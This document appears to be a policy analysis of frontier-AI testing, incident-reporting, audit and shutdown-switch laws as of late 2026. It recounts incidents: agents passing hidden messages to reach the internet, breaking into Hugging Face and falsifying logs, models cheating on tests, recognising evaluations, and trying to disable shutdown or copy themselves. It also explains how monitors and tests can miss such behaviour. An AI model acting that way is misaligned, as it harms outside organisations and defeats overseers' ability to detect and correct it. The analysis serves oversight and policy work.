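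The American laws leave the choice of tests to developers. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could write in its framework that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature first passed an audit clause, but it was dropped in negotiations heavily influenced by industry. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that a developer can satisfy the remaining requirements equally well with rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants".

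### How testers measure a dangerous ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation usually starts from one step of a threat model, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. Testers build tasks that require the same ability but should harm nobody. For hacking, they often set up a simulated network and hide a piece of data in it, called the flag. The model gets tools and a time limit, and succeeds if it retrieves the flag. Testers run each task many times and compare the success rate with that of human experts, or with a limit in the developer's framework. They normally switch off the model's safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who got past them.

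A high score is good evidence of the ability if the model solved the tasks as intended, but AISI, the British government's testing body, has caught models cheating. In one hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure.

A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in 10 percent of attempts. A tester who runs it once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Poor tools, a short time limit or leftover refusals can also hide an ability.

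The tasks may be faulty too. ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI was using in July 2026, has 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that some of those may have no known solution. If all 198 were unsolvable, a model that solved all the others would score only 78 percent. The EU Code is meant to prevent weak testing by calling for results from a "fully elicited" model, meaning one that testers have pushed to do its best.

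Tests can also hurt people. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag hacking challenge with its safeguards off and internet access on, which was AISI's standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its testing after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering its test designs. A law that requires such tests should also require containment, even though a sealed network is less like the one a real attacker would use.

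### What a clean record can prove

Other tests look for bad behaviour, and the result developers hope for is zero failures. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each test, and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

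(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean tests rule out failure rates above about 1 percent at that confidence level, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million. If one test fails, testers need about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim.

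A one-in-a-million failure would still occur about ten times a day on a service with ten million daily conversations. Whether a developer can afford to rule it out depends on the kind of test. At one cent per short question, three million tests cost $30,000. If each test is a long hacking task that costs $20 to run, they cost $60 million. (Both prices are invented.)

Small samples can miss even common failures. At the rate AISI saw with Mythos 5, a team that stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of seeing no failures.

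The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that their errors are independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. No number of clean runs on a properly sealed network would have shown how Claude behaves in that situation.

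### When the model suspects a test

The arithmetic is also of little use if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended), according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

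Earlier figures were lower, though they come from different tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29 percent for the first Mythos model in Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and higher figures in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic has also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in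 which direction.

Suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model would misuse its access in real work, and their test catches such a model nine times in ten. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Now suppose such a model recognises the test and behaves well in 90 percent of the runs it would otherwise have failed. The test then catches it only 9 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only from 10 percent to about 9, so the developer learns almost nothing. Running more tests doesn't help, because they measure only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

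A failed test is still informative, and so is a high score on a test of ability, but a low score would be misleading if the model deliberately did badly. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026) summarises AISI's finding that models could do this when told to, with no evidence that they did it spontaneously. That was in January, and several generations of models have appeared since.

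As of December 2026, a duty to prove a frontier model safe is impossible to meet as written, because there is no known method of proving this. None of the rules in the table contains that duty. A legislator who wants a numerical standard could require a developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model fails a named test less than once in 1,000 runs. That takes 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result would not show how the model behaves in other situations.

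A duty to *run tests and publish the results* is workable. It is most useful for tests of abilities, because a positive result gives software makers and governments time to prepare. Developers should also have to publish how many attempts and which tools the model had, how often its outputs raised the possibility that it was being tested, and whether it behaved differently in those runs. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a reassuring result means that the model is safe or that the test was weak. Developers already have much of it, so publishing it would take little extra work.

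### The break-in at Hugging Face

Because pre-release tests miss so much, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that safety should rest more on staged releases, live monitoring and incident handling. A reporting duty supports this only if it covers the right incidents. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows which incidents the current rules cover.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models. A research model that the company never intended to release, and that had weaker safeguards than its public products, did most of the damage. OpenAI meant the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) to work alone and without internet access. In May, during training, agents had begun leaving messages for one another in a system that stored software packages, and had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The people who responded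 when the system crashed in July didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant. They rebuilt the system, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests.

By 8 July the agents had a new board. About 1,200 of them found it, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find answers to the test. They broke into its servers on 11 July and spread further the next day. Some agents refused to take part. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected it to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company disclosed this publicly a day later.

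### Would the reporting rules have caught it?

California's rule would not have required a report of the hack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* explains why. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind covers catastrophes on the scale the law defines. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, which counts only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

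The fourth kind arguably applied, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own logs. But a developer can't confidently judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased, so a company that doesn't want to report an incident will usually find a reason not to. Legislators narrowed the rule on purpose, through late amendments that, according to the California Assembly, limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

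State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed. New York modelled its final text on SB 53, so it probably has the same gap. Its shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours instead of 15 days, applies only to incidents the law covers.

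OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, shows that this depended partly on luck. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written with finished AI systems in mind, and the only category that might cover the break-in is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI's research model was not on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, also took part in the attack. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might have argued that it didn't have to report the attack. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal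 users' credentials.

#### Reporting early enough to matter

If California's rule had covered the break-in, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it after discovering its role on 20 July. That deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company had disclosed the break-in publicly. A report filed then would be useful for learning from the incident, but it could not have protected Hugging Face.

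An earlier reporting trigger might have helped. LawAI recommends that developers report every case in which a model gets around their controls, whether or not it causes harm. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report what its internal team saw in late May by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the break-in. The state's emergency office would then have had a chance to act, but it would have needed to understand the report and ask OpenAI whether its agents could still reach the internet, which is a lot to expect of such an office.

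Such a rule also needs to require developers to search for incidents, because a developer can't report incidents it hasn't found. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins only by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, and that search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. LawAI therefore proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

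A duty to report every suspicious transcript would overwhelm the office that receives the reports. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, the first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found no new case of similar severity. A rule limited to confirmed events would produce far fewer reports. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. A small team could read reports on that many incidents.

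According to LawAI, an incident report to California needs to include little more than the date, a "short and plain" account of what happened, why the law covers it, and whether the model was in internal use. LaRoche notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

After the break-in, outside investigators depended on OpenAI to give them access. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. LawAI wants the state to be able to demand records and testimony, and it wants developers to keep the evidence for five years.

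As of December 2026, California's duty to report incidents is easy to meet but unlikely to help. According to Mission Local, it covered neither the OpenAI break-in nor the other cases that came to light in summer 2026, in which agents from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got into outsiders' systems. The duty would be workable with LawAI's broader list of events.

Defenders of SB 53 can fairly say that the legislature expected to revise it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law in *Trust but Verify* as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and they too want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. A state executive order has begun the revision by asking officials to propose a new definition that covers loss of control. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI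 has also asked for a stronger law.

### Do audits become paperwork?

According to the law firm Akerman, Illinois's auditors will determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols, and the law does not let the state decide which models are good or bad. Such an audit would have reported OpenAI's lack of monitoring on the ExploitGym tests only if the company's framework had promised to monitor such tests. OpenAI had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not run this software on those tests. The company now says that its current monitors, which it improved with the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

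Sceptics expect testing, audit and reporting duties to turn into form-filling. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises this concern about the quarterly risk summaries that large developers must file even when nothing has changed. New York City's hiring audits, which few employers published, lend the concern some support.

The usual reply is that listed companies have had outside audits for generations, and investors would trust their accounts much less without them. But auditors check those accounts against common standards that the company did not write. After Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, Congress also created a board to inspect the auditors. The board found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits it inspected in 2024, a rate that is high partly because it picks many risky audits to inspect.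 Illinois requires audits but sets no common standard, so a company with a vague framework will find it easy to pass.

The evidence is better on who should choose and pay the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution, and the firms tended to report readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment there, published in 2013, that assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging an AI company's safety practices is much harder than measuring smoke, but auditors hired by the company would face the same temptation to please their client.

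American aviation accident investigators work for an agency that neither regulates airlines nor sells aircraft, and they can demand evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked for this kind of access to OpenAI.

Pilots can also report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. Herbosch suggests a similar safe harbour for AI developers. It should cover the incident but not a failure to report it, or companies would have no reason to report quickly.

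Safety certification has failed in aviation too. The US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Aviation regulators can learn from decades of accidents involving similar aircraft, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months.

Illinois's duty to have an auditor check that a company followed its own framework is therefore feasible but, as worded, unlikely to help much. It will expose broken promises, which neither California nor New York has a clear way to do, and that may make companies keep their promises. It may also lead them to promise less. The smallest useful change would be to set minimum contents for frameworks, for which the EU Code is a ready model. The next would be to have the state assign the auditors and a common fund pay them.

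The timing of the checks also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which sells evaluations and so has a financial interest, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

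Illinois may never get to apply its rules, because a federal bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reports and replace them with federal duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill, warns that the override doesn't depend on those duties, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state laws would stay suspended with nothing in their place. It says one more sentence in the bill would fix this.

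## Shutdown switches for AI models

Another bill before Congress covers released models that go wrong after testing failed to catch the problem. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to turn their models off, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

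### What the bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. Its duties fall on companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

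- stop *inference*, the computing that turns a prompt into an answer
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

CISA must also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown. An incident is covered if a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring system. It is also covered if the model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, or if it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario" in the bill). Incidents during structured testing don't count. Companies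 have 15 days to report the others.

A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a shutdown clause. The table compares the House bill with SB 1047's final text, which the Legislature passed in August 2024.

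| | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty starts | Once the company sells access and earns enough from it | Before training begins |
| What the company must be able to stop | Inference, user access, single accounts, the whole system | Training, the model and its derivatives, if the developer controls them |
| Who can order a shutdown | The secretary of homeland security | A court, if the attorney general sues |
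| Copies outside the company's control | No exception | Outside the duty |
| Highest penalties | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, 30 percent for a repeat, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |

The House bill is still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which someone would have to introduce it again. He will then chair the House Democratic Caucus. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that he expects a Democratic House to vote on more AI bills. He also plans to release a separate bill on testing and disclosure by the end of the year.

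### Which copies a company can stop

An AI agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a description of the situation, the model returns the next action, and the program carries it out and reports the result. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can stop every loop at once by turning off the service that handles these requests. This is routine engineering. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all customers of two models less than five hours after the government's letter arrived. Programs that an agent has already installed on other machines would keep running, though, so somebody would have to find and remove them.

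The developer also needs a switch that the model cannot tamper with. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that locks out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. Developers can prepare for this by keeping the shutdown credentials on a separate system, letting data-centre staff cut the connection by hand, and rehearsing both kinds of shutdown.

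Many customers buy access to a model through a cloud company, which runs it in its own data centres. The developer can then stop the model only if the cloud company acts, so it needs a contract, a tested procedure and a contact who can be reached at any hour. None of this is technically hard, but the shutdown isn't complete until the slowest cloud company has acted. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down big customers' models themselves. The House bill covers a cloud company only if it earns $500 million from the model it offers.

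A bank or a defence ministry may want the model on its own servers. The developer can supply software that regularly requests a permit and shuts the model down without one. If each permit lasts 24 hours and the developer stops issuing them, a copy keeps running for another 12 hours on average and 24 at most. But if the permit server breaks down for a full day, every bank's copy stops even though nothing is wrong. Week-long permits make that accident less likely but raise the average delay to three and a half days. On a classified network with no outside connection, the customer has to control the switch. A skilled customer might remove the permit check, though few banks would have a reason to.

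A developer that has published a model's weights can close its own service and take down the download page, but people who already have copies can keep running them and delete any permit check. Lieu compares his bill to recalls of food, toys and cars. Recalls work because the maker can trace its products and most owners want a dangerous product fixed, but someone using a model to attack hospitals will not give it up.

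### The missing words about control

Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). That is true of a company that only publishes weights, because it doesn't offer a hosted service. But if a company published a model's weights, also sold access to the model, and earned enough, the bill would require it to be able to stop inference of its "covered technology". This requirement isn't limited to copies the company controls. Read literally, it includes copies on strangers' computers, and no known method can stop those.

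California legislators had already dealt with this problem. An early version of SB 1047 defined a shutdown as stopping "all copies and derivative models" on any computer in a person's control, and supporters of open models feared that only closed models could comply. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces the June 2024 amendment, which limited the duty to machines controlled by the developer or a cluster operator and excluded models released under a licence open to everyone. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still quoted the objection in August.

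Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, pointed out that the exception left open models impossible to shut down, which was the danger the clause addressed. A legislator who wants every dangerous model to have an off switch therefore has to restrict the publication of weights, because nothing can be done about them once they are published. That would be a much bigger step than requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, since it would also take open models away from the researchers and companies that use them legitimately.

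The House bill's revenue test has a drafting problem too. A company must have earned $500 million "from such technology" in the previous year. If the phrase means only the particular model, a new model would be exempt in its first calendar year, when it is likely to be the company's most capable. A court would probably read it as covering all of the company's large models, but CISA could remove the doubt when it updates the definitions.

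### How much harm a switch would prevent

Turning off a hosted model takes hours, but noticing a problem can take much longer. In July, eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's first alarm. Suppose an agent does the same amount of damage every day for ten days, and its developer can shut it down five hours after noticing. The switch prevents about 18 percent of the damage if the developer notices after eight days, and about 88 percent if it notices after one. Halving the shutdown time adds only about one percentage point in either case, so a duty to monitor would prevent far more damage than a faster switch.

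The government would usually learn of an incident even later, because a company has 15 days to report it. An order would mostly be useful when the company knows about the problem and refuses to act.

The bill does not clearly cover either of the two events that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached the internet, and that one of the models involved was already on sale, but OpenAI would have a good reply. The June dispute over Anthropic's models concerned a jailbreak, which the bill covers only if it leads to one of the four listed kinds of incident. SB 1047's clause would have applied to OpenAI's unreleased model, but it would not have stopped the break-in, because OpenAI could already halt its own test but did not know that it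 needed to.

#### The cost of switching off

A shutdown also hurts people who had nothing to do with the incident, such as a clinic that uses the model to write up patients' notes, so the milder steps in the bill are valuable. They let officials act earlier and shut the model down less often. In an invented example, an incident could cause $10 billion in damage. A shutdown would prevent all of it but cost users $500 million, while slowing the model would prevent half and cost $50 million. If officials could only shut the model down, they should do so when the chance of the damage is above 5 percent. If they could also slow it, they should start doing that at 1 percent and shut the model down only above 9 percent.

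The bill tells CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but does not tell the secretary to weigh that risk before issuing an order. SB 1047 required the developer to consider that risk at the time of the shutdown. Customers can reduce the disruption from a shutdown by arranging a fallback model. TechTarget advises companies to consider shutdown terms in their contracts with AI suppliers before any law requires it.

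#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what a shutdown switch can do against deliberate misuse. In *Open-weight models* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts them six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. On its general capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Open-weight models can already do serious damage. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The attacks cost about $1,000 each.

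If the government shut down a hosted model because criminals were hacking with it, the criminals could switch immediately to a somewhat weaker model that no one can turn off. Within about half a year, they could probably download one as good as the model that was shut down. Defenders could still use those months to repair software.

A shutdown switch is much more useful against accidents than against criminals, who can move to an open-weight model when theirs is turned off. If a company's agents start breaking into other firms on their own, turning off the model stops them, and nobody will move them to another model to continue the break-ins.

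### Who could misuse the power

Officials could easily find grounds for an order, because agents often do small things their operators did not intend. Lieu describes an agent that deleted a software company's production database in April while trying to fix a login problem. On a broad reading, every such mishap by a large company's model would be a loss-of-control scenario. Companies would have to report many of them, and a secretary who wanted to punish a company would almost always have a pretext. An order can also suspend any account that the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the terms of service, and a hostile official could use that power against a newspaper or a campaign group.

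The secretary must consult two other officials and report each order to Congress, and courts can review the orders. These checks are better than the procedure in June, when the government gave Anthropic no details of its concern. But the bill leaves the export-control power in place, so officials could still use it, and would probably have to for a jailbreak like the one in June.

Other governments worry about depending on technology that Washington can turn off. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats to push back against such talk. The worry is reasonable, but the June order had already cut off foreign users without this bill.

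### The comparison with the Clipper chip

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the switch a backdoor, like the government's access to calls encrypted with its 1993 Clipper chip. It argues that attackers can also use any built-in way to stop a system, and that banks, power grids and water systems will soon depend on AI agents. It concedes that the analogy has limits, because Clipper endangered the confidentiality of messages, while a shutdown switch endangers the availability of a service.

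A wrongful shutdown differs greatly from the theft of a message, because a company can restart its service but nobody can make a stolen message secret again. The government also planned to hold Clipper's keys, whereas the House bill gives it neither a key nor a connection to the switch. An official would order a shutdown, and the company's own staff would carry it out. For hosted models, the bill creates no new weakness, since any company that runs a service can already turn it off.

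The comparison works better for copies on customers' own servers. There, a permit server would be a new component, and an attacker who took it over could stop the model at every bank and hospital that used it. An accident can also cause widespread disruption. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. For a water utility, a switch that its own engineers control is much safer than a remote one.

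Critics have made the same comparison with the Chip Security Act, a bill about verifying where AI chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause, and adding one would answer part of the criticism.

### The sponsors' case

Lieu's best argument in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) is based on the June order. The government had to improvise with a trade law that had no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and Lieu writes that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". He is right, although his bill's list of incidents would not have covered the case he describes.

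Supporters also argue that no law guarantees that AI companies can turn off their most powerful systems. Companies have good reasons to keep that ability, but a rule can make them rehearse shutdowns, include their cloud partners and keep the evidence afterwards. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll shows support for the aim, which few critics dispute, but is little evidence about the bill's wording.

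As of December 2026, companies can meet the duty to maintain a switch for models that they or their cloud partners host, but the benefit is modest because most of these companies can already stop their models. A company that has also published the weights cannot meet the duty as written. Adding SB 1047's phrase "controlled by a developer" would fix this. The government could use the power to order a shutdown, but it is unlikely to help much until incidents are detected sooner. The most useful addition would be a duty to monitor agents while they run, including during tests, and to stop them when an alarm goes off, without waiting for a federal order.
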